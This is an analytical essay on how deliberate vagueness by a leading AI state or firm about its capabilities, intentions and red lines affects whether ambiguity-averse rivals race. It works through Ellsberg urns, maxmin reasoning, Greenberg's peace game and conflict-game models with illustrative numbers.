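# Deliberate strategic ambiguity about AI capabilities and intentions, and how ambiguity-averse rivals respond

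## What deliberate vagueness is and how an ambiguity-averse rival reads it

Strategic ambiguity is deliberate vagueness by a state or firm about its capabilities, intentions or red lines. Governments have long used it with nuclear weapons and the defence of Taiwan, and the states and companies that lead in artificial intelligence can do the same. Here, the leader is the party that chooses how much to reveal, and the rival is the party that must respond. The rival can hold back, or it can race, which means speeding up its own AI development in ways that sacrifice safety or stability. The question is whether the leader's vagueness makes the rival more or less likely to race.

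How a rival reads vagueness depends largely on what it fears. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the usual motive for racing as the worry that an opponent will reach a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define this as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep doing so indefinitely. Nobody can observe such an advantage before it exists, so the rival has to estimate how close the leader is, and what the leader would do with the advantage, from whatever the leader lets it see.

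### What a leader can leave vague

Capability ambiguity is vagueness about what a party's systems can do, or whether they exist. A laboratory creates it by announcing that it has trained a much stronger model without releasing the model or any test results.

Intention ambiguity concerns how a party plans to use what it has. A government that promises to "win the AI race" has not said what it hopes to gain by winning. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, sets out six "theories of victory", or accounts of how an AI lead could become something worth having, such as profit or military victory. A foreign ministry that hears only the slogan has to guess which of these that government has in mind, if any.

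Red-line ambiguity is vagueness about which act by a rival would bring a response, or what the response would be. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States use some of it. To counter the theft of model weights (the trained numbers that make up an AI system) and attacks on AI infrastructure, it proposes a detailed, largely classified policy for officials and a public posture that is "concise and deliberately less specific". A foreign intelligence service would learn that stealing weights has consequences, but not how large a theft would trigger them or how severe they would be.

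A leader can be open about its AI capabilities but vague about its intentions, or the reverse. Publishing every test score, for example, doesn't reveal how it plans to use its AI. Patell and Guest therefore separate an adversary's doubt that the United States is on track for a decisive advantage from its doubt that the United States would use one to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling".

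### Secrecy, bluff and ignorance

Secrecy works best when the rival does not know that anything is hidden. The Chinese foreign-policy slogan "hide your strength, bide your time" is advice to be secretive, since a rival that sees little of a country's strength should have little fear of it. A deliberately vague leader instead wants the rival to wonder about its capabilities or intentions without learning the answer. The strategy in *AI Security Priorities* keeps the internal policy secret and the public policy ambiguous.

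A bluff is a definite but false claim, and its weakness is that someone may call it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) noted that a threatener who says only that he may act can console himself that he never promised to act if he backs down. But his opponent then has more reason to think that, given a clear choice, he will not act.

Some uncertainty is not deliberate. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI can deliver a decisive strategic advantage at all, since the holder would also have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. This doubt would remain even if Washington disclosed everything it knows. Rivals also add uncertainty of their own. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts interpreted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. The analysts treated a private firm's capabilities as an extension of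 American state power. A leader can remove the doubt created by its own silence, but it has much less influence over doubt from these other sources.

### Risk and ambiguity

In decision theory, "ambiguity" has a narrower meaning than vagueness. Uncertainty is called risk when the probabilities are known, as with a fair die, and ambiguity when they are unknown. A leader's vagueness produces ambiguity only if the rival cannot work out the probabilities by other means. Wright observes in *Risk and ambiguity in the Gray Zone*, a brief paper on confrontations short of open war, that good baseline data can turn an ambiguous event into a risky one.

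People treat known and unknown odds differently. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, made the case with two imaginary urns while he was working on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion. If drawing a red ball wins $100, most people choose to draw from the urn with known contents. If black wins instead, most choose the same urn again. The first choice implies that they think the unknown urn has fewer than 50 red balls, and the second that it has fewer than 50 black ones. Both cannot be true of an urn with 100 balls, so no single probability estimate explains the pair of choices.

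Ellsberg insisted that this behaviour was deliberate and orderly. Leonard Savage was among those who made such choices and stuck to them, even though they violate his own axioms of rational choice. The preference for known odds over unknown odds is now called ambiguity aversion.

### The prior set and the maxmin rule

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the preference a precise form. Their decision maker has too little information to settle on one probability estimate and so keeps a whole set of them, the prior set. The maxmin rule then says: judge each option by its lowest expected payoff over the prior set, and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. In symbols, the value of an option *a* is

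V(*a*) = min over *p* in *C* of E*ₚ*[u(*a*)],

where *C* is the prior set, *p* is one estimate in it, u measures how much the decision maker values an outcome, and E*ₚ* is the average computed with *p*.

Ellsberg's other urn illustrates the rule. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Each bet pays $100 if it wins, and for simplicity we assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to the bettor.

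| Winning colour | Winning balls out of 90 | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | $33 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | $67 |

Someone following the rule prefers betting on red to betting on black, and betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow, as most people do. Their assumption about the urn changes with the bet: they judge a bet on black as if the urn had no black balls, and a bet on red or yellow as if all 60 unknown balls were black.

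A maxmin chooser also likes to hedge. Bets on black and on yellow are each worth $0 in the worst case, but tossing a coin to choose between them is worth $33 whatever the proportion of black to yellow. Gilboa and Schmeidler include this preference for mixing in their axioms.

Ambiguity can also be deliberate. Sass (2013), in *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity*, lets players in a game base their moves on an urn with 100 red and blue balls, where everyone knows only that between 30 and 50 are red. (Her player cannot look inside either, unlike a government that knows its own arsenal.) Suppose a rival can take a sure $35 or a bet that pays $100 on red. A rival that works from a single best guess of 40 red balls values the bet at $40 and takes it. A maxmin rival values it at $30, the worst case, and takes the $35. If the owner of the urn then proves that between 38 and 42 balls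 are red, the best guess is still 40, but the maxmin rival now values the bet at $38 and takes it. A leader can therefore change such a rival's behaviour by widening or narrowing the range without moving its midpoint.

The maxmin rule decides the rival's choice only when its estimates disagree about which option is better. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper by Gilboa and co-authors, distinguishes options that are better on every estimate in the set from options that are better only when compared by their minimums. If racing beats holding back on every estimate the rival entertains, it will race whether or not it is pessimistic, and more or less vagueness within that range won't change its choice.

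### How pessimistic are real decision makers?

Maxmin is an extreme form of ambiguity aversion because it considers only the worst estimate, however far-fetched. Governments may well not behave that way. Ellsberg's milder rule averaged the worst case with a best estimate, weighted by the decision maker's confidence in that estimate. Another variant averages the worst case with the best case.

Experiments support only a general tendency toward ambiguity aversion. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, review decades of experiments and report aversion among business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives as well as students. But it shrinks substantially when people price each bet separately instead of comparing two side by side. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, ran a version of the urn experiment and found that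 aversion was only a secondary phenomenon.

People sometimes seek ambiguity. Machina and Siniscalchi describe subjects who dislike unclear odds when a loss is improbable, but prefer them when a loss is likely and the uncertainty is about their small chance of avoiding it. It is very uncertain whether governments share this pattern. If they do, a rival that thinks disaster is unlikely but can't say how unlikely would be the most averse to ambiguity, while a rival that already expects to lose the AI contest might welcome a gamble with unclear odds.

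An observer who sees only a person's choices also cannot tell whether that person considers a wide range of possibilities or treats a narrower range more pessimistically. For example, one person might think the 90-ball urn could hold anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls, and give the worst case two-thirds of the weight and the best case one-third. Another might think it holds between 20 and 40 and, as a pure maxmin chooser, consider only the worst case. Both would value every bet in the table identically. A leader watching a rival arm faces much the same problem.

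### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

The classic argument for uncertain threats does not depend on ambiguity aversion. Schelling wrote that, as a rule, a threatener must say it will act, because saying it may act admits that it has kept the power to decide. His exception is the threat that leaves something to chance, where the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. A limited war or a heightened alert, for example, could turn into general war through a false alarm, panic or misreading, even if neither side wants it. The threatener cannot create this risk just by announcing it. It has to do something that makes events harder to control, which puts both sides in danger.

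Schelling uses the example of a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war. If a rival would gain 4 units from aggression without war and lose 100 if war came, its average payoff from aggression would be 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 100 = −1.2, so the known odds are enough to deter it.

If the odds are unknown but lie between 0 and 6 in 100, a rival that uses the midpoint, 3 in 100, expects 0.97 × 4 − 0.03 × 100 = 0.88 and goes ahead. A maxmin rival assumes the worst case, 6 in 100. It expects 0.94 × 4 − 0.06 × 100 = −2.24, so the vagueness itself deters it.

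Wright treats risk and ambiguity as separate tools. NATO troops in the Baltic states are unambiguously present and create a risk of escalation, whereas a vague threshold creates ambiguity and spares the threatener some embarrassment if someone crosses it. Schelling's own cases don't separate the two as clearly, since he calls the odds of general war a matter of judgement. But the two tools do work differently, and the difference matters for AI. A government that hints it may punish the theft of model weights has usually kept the decision for itself, which makes the threat weak by Schelling's standard. How well the hint deters depends on the rival's guess about that decision, and on how the rival behaves when it has no good basis for a guess.

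### Caution or arming

One prediction is that vagueness makes the rival cautious. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, analyse a small power that may or may not have advanced weapons and a big power deciding whether to attack it. By refusing inspections, the small power can create "deterrence by doubt", in which the big power holds off because its target might be armed. Under some conditions doubt replaces the weapons, since a country already protected by uncertainty has less reason to pay for an arsenal. They contrast this with the conventional view that ambiguity is bad for peace, but concede that hidden information can lead to damaging mistakes. The players in their model assign ordinary probabilities to what they don't know. An ambiguity-averse attacker should be warier still, provided that attacking is the option with the unknown downside.

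The opposite prediction is that the rival arms against the worst case. Patell and Guest warn that fear of American dominance could push foreign governments into reckless AI development or preventive conflict. They also find some comfort in uncertainty, because an adversary expects to be overpowered only if it believes three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it would use that advantage to overpower the adversary. If each has an even chance and the three are independent, the probability that all are true is one in eight. That comfort depends on the rival having a single estimate for each probability. If it can say only that each lies between 10 and 90 per cent, a maxmin rival plans for the worst estimate, which is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent.

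The same pessimism can therefore lead a rival to race or to hold back, depending on which option has the unknown odds. If racing might bring a punishment of unknown severity, the rival holds back to avoid that worst case. It races if the worst case comes from holding back, which might leave it exposed to a leader of unknown strength and purpose.

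## Models in which the rival reasons from the worst case

A few invented numbers show when a pessimistic rival races and when it holds back.

### An illustrative race

The payoffs in this example are invented for illustration. Let p be the chance that the leader seeks dominance. If the rival holds back, it gets 6 when the leader doesn't seek dominance and 0 when the leader does. If the rival races, it gets 4 and 2 respectively. Racing therefore works like insurance, since it gives the rival 2 less than holding back when the leader doesn't seek dominance and 2 more when the leader does.

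A rival that puts p at 0.4 expects 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 from holding back and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 from racing, so it holds back. If the leader says so little about its plans that the rival can only place p between 0.1 and 0.7, both options do worst at p = 0.7. Holding back is worth 1.8 there and racing 2.6, so a rival that follows the maxmin rule races, even though the midpoint of its range is still 0.4 and the leader's intentions haven't changed. If the leader then convinces the rival that p lies between 0.3 and 0.45, the worst case moves to 0.45, where holding back is worth 3.3 and racing 3.1, so the rival holds back again.

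A maxmin rival's choice depends only on its highest estimate of p. The two options are worth the same at p = 0.5, so the rival races whenever that estimate is above 0.5. A leader could therefore reveal a great deal without changing the rival's choice. For example, cutting the range from 0.1–0.7 to 0.35–0.55 makes it two-thirds narrower, but the rival still races because 0.55 is above 0.5.

Patell and Guest describe two ways for the United States to make a promise of restraint believable. Washington could convince adversaries that it would not want to trample them even if it easily could, which in the example would lower the rival's highest estimate of p. Or it could change its own incentives and options so that trampling became unattractive or impossible. Patell and Guest call actions that remove the option "foreclosure guarantees". Such an action would raise the rival's payoff from holding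 back if the leader's aims turn out to be bad. If that payoff rose from 0 to 1.5, holding back would be worth 2.85 at p = 0.7, against 2.6 for racing, so the rival would hold back even though it had learned nothing about the leader's aims.

Vagueness about a threat has the opposite effect. Suppose the rival now worries only about whether the leader would punish it for racing, say by sabotaging its data centres. Racing is worth 8 to the rival if the leader does not punish it and −4 if the leader does, while holding back is worth 3 either way. If the rival knows that the chance of punishment, q, is 0.3, racing is worth 4.4 on average and the rival races. If the leader is vague about what it would punish, so that q could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, racing is worth only 2 in the worst case (q = 0.5), and the rival holds back.

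| What the rival thinks | Holding back | Racing | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | Hold back |
| p is between 0.1 and 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | Race |
| p is between 0.3 and 0.45 | 3.3 | 3.1 | Hold back |
| q is 0.3 | 3 | 4.4 | Race |
| q is between 0.1 and 0.5 | 3 | 2 | Hold back |

In these models, the rival judges each option by its worst possible outcome, so vagueness counts against the option whose worst outcome it makes worse. Vagueness about the leader's intentions counts mainly against holding back, while vagueness about the leader's red line counts only against racing.

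A leader may well be vague about both its intentions and its threat. Suppose the original payoffs hold, with p between 0.1 and 0.7, but racing also carries a chance q, between 0.1 and 0.5, of a further loss L. At worst, racing is now worth 2.6 − 0.5L and holding back is still worth 1.8, so the rival holds back only if L exceeds 1.6. If the rival knew that q was 0.3, L would have to exceed about 2.7, so when the leader is vague about the threat, a smaller loss is enough to deter the rival. But the leader needs the threat only because it was vague about its intentions. If it were vaguer still about them, so that p could be as high as 0.9, L would have to exceed 3.2, with q again between 0.1 and 0.5.

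The threat can also increase the fear that it has to overcome, because a leader that hints at sabotage looks more like one that seeks dominance. If the hint raised the rival's highest estimate of p from 0.7 to 0.8, the loss needed to restrain the rival would rise from 1.6 to 2.4.

These results depend on how much weight the rival gives the worst case. Suppose it follows Ellsberg's milder rule and weights the worst case and its best guess equally. If its best guess for p is 0.4, vague intentions make holding back worth 2.7 and racing 2.9, so it still races. If its best guess for q is 0.3, the vague threat makes holding back worth 3 and racing 3.2, so it races in that case too. Vague intentions cause racing if the worst case gets just over a third of the weight, but the vague threat prevents racing only if the worst case gets more than 58 per cent. Other payoffs could reverse this order, but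 a leader can't assume that a rival pessimistic enough to race because of vague intentions is also pessimistic enough to be deterred by a vague threat.

### Which reports a pessimist believes

In the example the rival simply has a range of estimates. In practice it would get that range from reports about the leader, and it may not know how reliable they are. Ui (2023), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, examines how maxmin players treat reports of unknown quality. (The "strategic ambiguity" of the title is a player's ignorance of the odds of what others will do. Nobody in the model is deliberately vague.)

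In Ui's simplest case, many players decide whether to invest in a project. Each investor gains 2 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, while players who stay out gain nothing. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and the project succeeds only if they are good and more than two-thirds of the players invest. Without any reports, the two stable outcomes are that everyone invests and that nobody does.

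Now each player receives a private report on whether conditions are good or bad. No player knows how likely the reports are to be correct. The probability could be anywhere from one half, which would make them worthless, to one, which would make them perfect. A player told that conditions are bad assumes that the reports are perfect, so the project is sure to fail. A player told that conditions are good assumes that the reports are worthless. In that case, half of the other players have been told that conditions are bad and will stay out, leaving too few investors for the project to succeed, so nobody invests, whatever their report.

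These players trust the source only when the news is bad. They would be better off with reports that everyone knew were worthless, because then they could all ignore the reports and invest.

Mutual restraint among several AI developers could have the same structure. Suppose a developer benefits from restraint only if the leader is sincere and most of the others also hold back, while racing brings a modest but dependable benefit. If the developers then received reports about the leader's sincerity but could not tell how reliable those reports were, all of them would race, including those whose reports were reassuring. This assumes that racing is the dependable option, which would not be true if the leader might punish it.

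Ui's general result is that information of ambiguous quality makes more players choose the option with a constant payoff. Speculators get a constant payoff by not attacking a currency, so such information makes a currency crisis less likely. Creditors get one by refusing to renew a loan, so it makes a debt crisis more likely. Ui cites earlier work in which information that players know to be poor instead makes a currency crisis more likely and, in a standard model, leaves the chance of a debt crisis unchanged. An intelligence service that knows its sources are bad may therefore advise its government differently from one that can't tell how good they are.

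The worst case also depends on which dangers the rival considers. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, considers an agent that has found another and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither, without knowing who else is nearby. The problem comes from the "Dark Forest" argument that a civilisation should destroy any other it detects. In one example, the other agent is a known aggressor. With no third parties, striking it gives an expected survival of 2.63 time steps out of three, against 1.91 for doing neither. But an unseen third party might attack an agent that strikes and help one that does not. Striking is certain to remain the better choice only if the chance that a third party acts is at most 44.5 per cent. When the agent looks 200 steps ahead instead of two, this limit falls to 3.9 per cent.

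More generally, Dam proves that no case for striking first is secure against an even chance that a third party acts, unless the agent knows that every other course would destroy it. This result concerns attacks, so it does not apply to a rival that only races. But it is a problem for a government that considers preventive action against a leader and lists only what the leader might do to it, because its supposedly cautious plan leaves out the bad outcomes that involve a third party.

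### Greenberg's peace negotiation

Against a single rival, a leader can get the same response with a known risk as with a vague one. In the threat example, a maxmin rival that faces a range from 0.1 to 0.5 acts as if the chance of punishment were 0.5. The leader could get that response by committing to punish half the time and saying so, but vagueness spares it from having to punish that often. With two rivals, vagueness can achieve more than a known risk could, provided that they fear opposite things.

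Riedel and Sass (2011), in *The strategic use of ambiguity*, demonstrate this with "Ellsberg games", in which players can base their moves on draws from urns with partly unknown contents. When a player has only two moves, a strategy is an interval of probabilities for one of them, such as "between 40 and 60 per cent". All players follow the maxmin rule, and they are in an Ellsberg equilibrium when none can raise its lowest expected payoff by changing only its own strategy.

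Their main example is a negotiation that the game theorist Greenberg published in 2000. Two small countries, A and B, choose between war and peace. A chooses first, and B chooses only if A has chosen peace. If either chooses war, a superpower must punish one country and support the other, but it cannot tell which started the fighting.

| What happens | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Payoff to superpower |
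|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose peace | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A starts a war, superpower punishes A | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| A starts a war, superpower punishes B | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| B starts a war, superpower punishes B | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| B starts a war, superpower punishes A | 3 | 9 | 0 |

The superpower does best under peace. If war comes, it wants to punish the country that started it. Each small country is tempted to start a war because it would get a payoff of 9 if the superpower took its side.

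Without ambiguity, the game has only one Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In this equilibrium, A is equally likely to choose war or peace, B always chooses war, and the superpower is equally likely to punish either country. War is therefore certain, and the average payoffs are 4.5 for each country and 0.5 for the superpower.

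Known odds cannot keep the peace if both countries are considering war. A's expected payoff from starting a war is 9 multiplied by the probability that the superpower punishes B. Peace gives A a payoff of 4, so A prefers peace only if the superpower would punish A with a probability of at least 5/9. Likewise, B prefers peace only if its own probability of punishment is at least 5/9. The two probabilities must add up to one, so the superpower can deter either country but not both.

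Now suppose the superpower uses an urn, so that everyone knows only that it would punish A with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A assumes the worst case, 0.6, and values war at 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. B's worst case is that the probability is 0.4 for A and therefore 0.6 for B, so B also values war at 3.6. Both prefer the 4 from peace. The two worst-case probabilities of punishment add up to 120 per cent, although the actual probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

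Sass shows that any interval that starts below 4/9 and ends above 5/9 supports peace, so the superpower doesn't need to fine-tune its vagueness. It also has no reason to abandon that vagueness, because it gets a payoff of 4 as long as the peace holds and never has to draw from the urn. If the countries are less pessimistic, the superpower needs a wider interval. Countries that give equal weight to the worst case and to a best guess of one half would keep the peace only if the interval ran from below 39 per cent to above 61 per cent.

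This arrangement raises the superpower's payoff from 0.5 to 4, while each small country gets 4 instead of an average of 4.5. The small countries accept less because they dislike the unclear odds.

Greenberg related the game to the US-mediated talks between Egypt and Israel after the 1973 war. In Henry Kissinger's account, the talks succeeded partly because both sides feared punishment if negotiations broke down. Sass calls the story a first piece of evidence that Ellsberg equilibria may capture some real situations better than Nash equilibria do. The evidence is thin, because two governments can both fear American punishment without either of them reasoning from a set of probabilities. As Sass acknowledges, several other equilibrium concepts also allow peace in this game without any ambiguity. For example, A and B might hold different beliefs about whom the superpower would punish, and as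 long as peace held, neither would find out if it was wrong.

The game also differs from an AI race because the superpower is a mediator that wants peace between two other players, and neither fears what the superpower would do if both behaved well. An AI leader is usually one of the racers. The model would apply only if the leader were policing restraint between two other developers, and both believed that restraint kept them safe from the leader.

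### Limits and immunisation

Sass proves that every Nash equilibrium of a game remains an equilibrium when the players gain access to urns. Greenberg's game therefore still has a war equilibrium alongside the peaceful one. Deliberate ambiguity makes peace possible, but the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium will occur.

A player in a Nash equilibrium also cannot gain by becoming ambiguous on its own. In Sass's example, two players each get 3 if they coordinate on one pair of moves, 1 if they coordinate on another, and nothing otherwise. If both are stuck at 1 and one starts using an urn, the other has no reason to change its move, so the urn only adds a chance of getting nothing.

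Vagueness cannot make players choose an option that is worse for them whatever the others do. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium when players can use urns. If an AI race between two parties has this structure, neither can restrain the other by being unpredictable in the race. Sass finds an equilibrium with cooperation, however, when a third player joins the game as a mediator. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, ambiguity does not change the equilibrium payoffs.

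In practice someone would have to fill the urn, and Sass asks the reader to imagine an independent laboratory that does so and reports the draw truthfully. One real-life analogue is a tax authority that selects people for inspection by a method so complicated that even the authority can't work out the odds, which protects its staff from bribery. Another is a minister who announces a law without knowing how much of it the legislature will pass. A government with a secret plan for responding to the theft of model weights does not fit the model, since Sass's players know no more about their own urns than their opponents do. A government whose response would depend on an argument between ministers, courts and allies is closer to it.

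The other player may have a defence, too. Sass defines an immunisation strategy as one that gives a player the same expected payoff whatever the opponent does, so the opponent's vagueness cannot change that payoff. Her example is a version of Matching Pennies, a game in which each player picks heads or tails. The first player gets 3 if both pick heads, 1 if both pick tails, and −1 if they differ. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player picks heads half the time, the second picks heads a third of the time, and the first player's expected payoff is 1/3.

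Suppose the second player becomes ambiguous and picks heads with a probability somewhere between 1/4 and 1/2. If the first player keeps to its even odds, its worst-case payoff falls to 1/4. If it instead picks heads a third of the time, it gets 1/3 on average whether the opponent picks heads (3 × 1/3 − 2/3) or tails (−1/3 + 2/3), so the ambiguity no longer matters to it. Sass had expected to find equilibria in which both players were ambiguous around their Nash strategies, and was surprised that immunisation rules them out in this game.

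Immunity isn't always available or worth having. Sass gives another game in which one of a player's moves always yields 0 and the other yields either 1 or 2. Only the first move immunises the player, and no sensible player would choose it.

In the illustrative race, a rival worried about the leader's intentions cannot make its payoff independent of them, because holding back and racing both yield less when the leader seeks dominance. It needs an option that yields more in that case. Suppose it can strengthen its defences, which yields 2 if the leader is harmless and 5 if the leader seeks dominance. With p between 0.1 and 0.7, defence alone yields 2.3 in the worst case, less than the 2.6 from racing. But suppose payoffs scale with the resources committed, and the rival puts two-thirds into defence and the rest into whatever it would do while holding back. It then gets about 3.3 whether or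 not the leader seeks dominance, so it does better than racing's worst case and the leader's vagueness no longer affects its payoff.

Whether immunisation is good or bad for a vague leader therefore depends on how the rival can protect itself. If it can do so by holding back, as in the threat example, it does what the leader wants. If it can do so only by speeding up its AI programme, the leader's vagueness encourages the conduct it was meant to prevent.

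### A guarantee that two parties read differently

Promises to defend an ally also give two parties opposite worst cases. A firm promise can cause moral hazard, in which the ally takes more risks or spends less on its own defence because it expects someone else to bear part of the burden. A vague promise might avoid this, but vague promises have a poor reputation. In *Constructing International Security*, Benson gives the July 1914 crisis as perhaps the most famous case. Edward Grey, the British foreign minister, would not promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral or give France and Russia a firm guarantee, and critics have blamed that vagueness for the war.

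In *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, Stanca and Porcellacchia (2023) use a formal model to argue for ambiguity. A great power decides whether to protect a smaller actor against another great power, with the United States, Taiwan and China as the motivating example. Declaring neutrality invites an attack, while promising protection leads the smaller actor to cut its own defence spending. They find that the strategy that deters most is ambiguous in Ellsberg's sense, with China deterred as if the United States would certainly defend Taiwan and Taiwan preparing as if it would not.

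Some illustrative numbers, which are not theirs, show how one statement can have both effects. Suppose an attacker gains 6 if the protector stays out and loses 4 if the protector intervenes. The attacker holds back only if the chance of intervention is above 60 per cent. Suppose also that the smaller party can spend 3 on defences that would save it 5 if it fought alone and nothing if help came. The defences are worth buying only if that chance is below 40 per cent. No single probability meets both conditions. At 50 per cent, for example, the attacker attacks and the smaller party has not armed.

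If the protector instead leaves the chance anywhere between 20 and 80 per cent, a maxmin attacker plans for 80. It expects 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 4 = −2 from attacking, so it does not attack. The smaller party plans for 20 per cent. At that chance, an outlay of 3 on defences saves it an expected 4, so it arms. As in Greenberg's game, vagueness works because the two parties plan for opposite ends of the same range. It would stop working if either party were much less pessimistic, or if the smaller party had good private information about what its protector would do.

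Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay accept that alliances cause moral hazard but find that it can improve security. An ally with extra resources behind it is more willing to fight back, and a potential aggressor that knows this may not start a crisis. Stanca and Porcellacchia are concerned with an ally that spends less on weapons, whereas Benson and colleagues emphasise its greater readiness to use the weapons it has. If the second effect is larger, a protector that keeps its ally in doubt may weaken deterrence.

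Stanca and Porcellacchia also find that, in their model, only a great power sufficiently stronger than its competitor can use an ambiguous guarantee. Once the competitor is nearly as strong, it can offer guarantees of its own, and the smaller partner can change sides. The protector then makes a firm commitment, accepting weaker deterrence to keep its partner. The partner is probably open to another offer because it plans as if it will be abandoned, and so has little to lose. Stanca and Porcellacchia argued in 2023 that the model could explain why the United States was, in their view, about to give up its ambiguity towards Taiwan. They also use it to explain why great powers take on more commitments as the balance of power evens out, as happened with NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

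An AI leader could likewise only leave its partners unsure whether it would protect them, or give them access to its best systems, as long as no competitor could make them a comparable offer.

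## Models in which the rival works with probabilities

A rival can race out of fear without planning for the worst case. The players in the models below put a single probability distribution over everything they cannot observe and maximise their average payoff. Hidden information still changes what they do, so much of the effect of vagueness does not depend on ambiguity aversion.

### How a few aggressors frighten the rest

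Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, present a conflict game in which two governments choose at the same time between an aggressive action, such as developing new weapons, and a peaceful one. An aggressive government always loses c, but gains μ if the other is peaceful. A peaceful government loses d if the other is aggressive.

| Payoff to one government | Other is aggressive | Other is peaceful |
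|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | −c | μ − c |
| Peaceful | −d | 0 |

The loss d is larger than the gain μ. Each government knows its own c, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and an upper limit, c̄. If the aggressive action is racing, d is the harm from holding back while the other side races, and each government is unsure how reluctant the other is to race.

Suppose μ is 1, d is 4 and c̄ is 5. A government is aggressive if its cost is below 1 and peaceful if its cost is above 4, whatever its opponent does. Each of these groups makes up a fifth of the possible governments. The other three-fifths want to match their opponent.

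A government with a cost of 1.5 belongs to this middle group and would stay peaceful if it were sure that its opponent would too. But there is at least a 20 per cent chance that the opponent is aggressive by nature. At those odds, peace is worth −0.2 × 4 = −0.8 and aggression 0.8 × 1 − 1.5 = −0.7, so the government chooses aggression. So does every government with a cost below 1.6, which raises the chance of meeting an aggressor to 32 per cent. At 32 per cent, governments with costs up to 1.96 become aggressive as well, then those with costs up to about 2.18, and so on. The process settles at the cutoff

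x̂ = μc̄ / (c̄ − (d − μ)) = 5 / (5 − 3) = 2.5.

Half of all governments are therefore aggressive, although only a fifth are aggressive by nature, and both sides stay peaceful only a quarter of the time. If they could see each other's costs, mutual peace would be a stable outcome whenever neither cost was below 1, which is 64 per cent of the time. (It would not be guaranteed, because two governments that each expect aggression would still have reason to be aggressive.)

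The governments that are always peaceful stop the spiral from spreading. If c̄ is below d, no such governments exist and every government is aggressive, however rare the natural aggressors are. With μ at 0.1, d at 4 and c̄ at 3.9, fewer than 3 per cent of governments are aggressive by nature, but each round of reasoning raises the cutoff by another 0.1 until it covers every government.

Talk can sometimes break the spiral, even though a would-be aggressor also wants to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which governments with middling costs send a hawkish message, while the most aggressive and the most peaceful send a dovish one. Two governments that both sound hawkish leave each other alone, because each can tell that the other is not an aggressor by nature. When one sounds hawkish and the other dovish, both act aggressively. When both sound dovish, the peaceful ones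 hold back and risk facing an aggressor. Governments with middling costs are willing to sound hawkish because they care most about knowing what the other side will do. Their hawkish messages also set them apart from the natural aggressors, so fear of those aggressors no longer spreads through them to everyone else. As μ approaches zero, the chance of peace in this equilibrium approaches one.

Outsiders can make the spiral worse. Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist who wants his own government to be aggressive and knows how close it is to aggression. He makes a provocative statement only when it would make his government aggressive. His silence is alarming too, because it could mean that his government is already aggressive and he has no need to provoke it. Both governments would be better off without him, but neither can safely ignore him while it expects the other to react.

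### When fear makes a rival back down

In the conflict game, a government that expects aggression has more reason to be aggressive itself. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, contrast this with disputes in which one side's aggression makes the other back down. In their example, two countries can each send soldiers into a disputed territory. A country that goes in alone takes the territory with little loss, but if both go in, a war could easily follow.

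In a numerical example, sending troops is worth between −1 and 4 to each country, with every value equally likely and known only to the country itself. A clash lowers each side's payoff by 4, and letting the other side take the territory lowers it by 1. A country then sends troops if it values doing so at more than three times the chance that its opponent sends them. In equilibrium, half of the countries send troops, those that value it at more than 1.5. If every country were sure that its opponent would stay at home, 80 per cent would send them. The chance of meeting an aggressor therefore restrains 30 per cent of countries, whereas in the earlier example it drove 30 per cent into aggression.

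Worst-case reasoning strengthens both effects. In each example, the opponent has a 50 per cent chance of being aggressive. Suppose a maxmin government knows only that this chance is between 30 and 70 per cent, and so plans for 70. In the conflict game, it is aggressive at any cost below 3.1 instead of 2.5. In the territorial dispute, it sends troops only for a gain above 2.1 instead of 1.5. A government that fears being left behind more than it fears a race in which both sides cut corners is in something like the conflict game, so its opponent's vagueness makes it more likely to race. If it fears such a race more than being left behind, the vagueness may hold it back.

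### Hiding an arsenal from a greedy or fearful rival

Sobel (1992), in *How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies*, made an early case that uncertainty about weapons can keep the peace. In his example, a country wins if it attacks an opponent with fewer weapons and suffers badly if it attacks one with more, so not knowing the size of the opponent's arsenal may deter it from attacking. But if countries can prove how many weapons they have, those with large arsenals will want to do so, and rivals will start to take silence as a sign of weakness. Eventually both countries disclose, one of them attacks in almost all circumstances, and both are worse off on average than if neither could prove anything.

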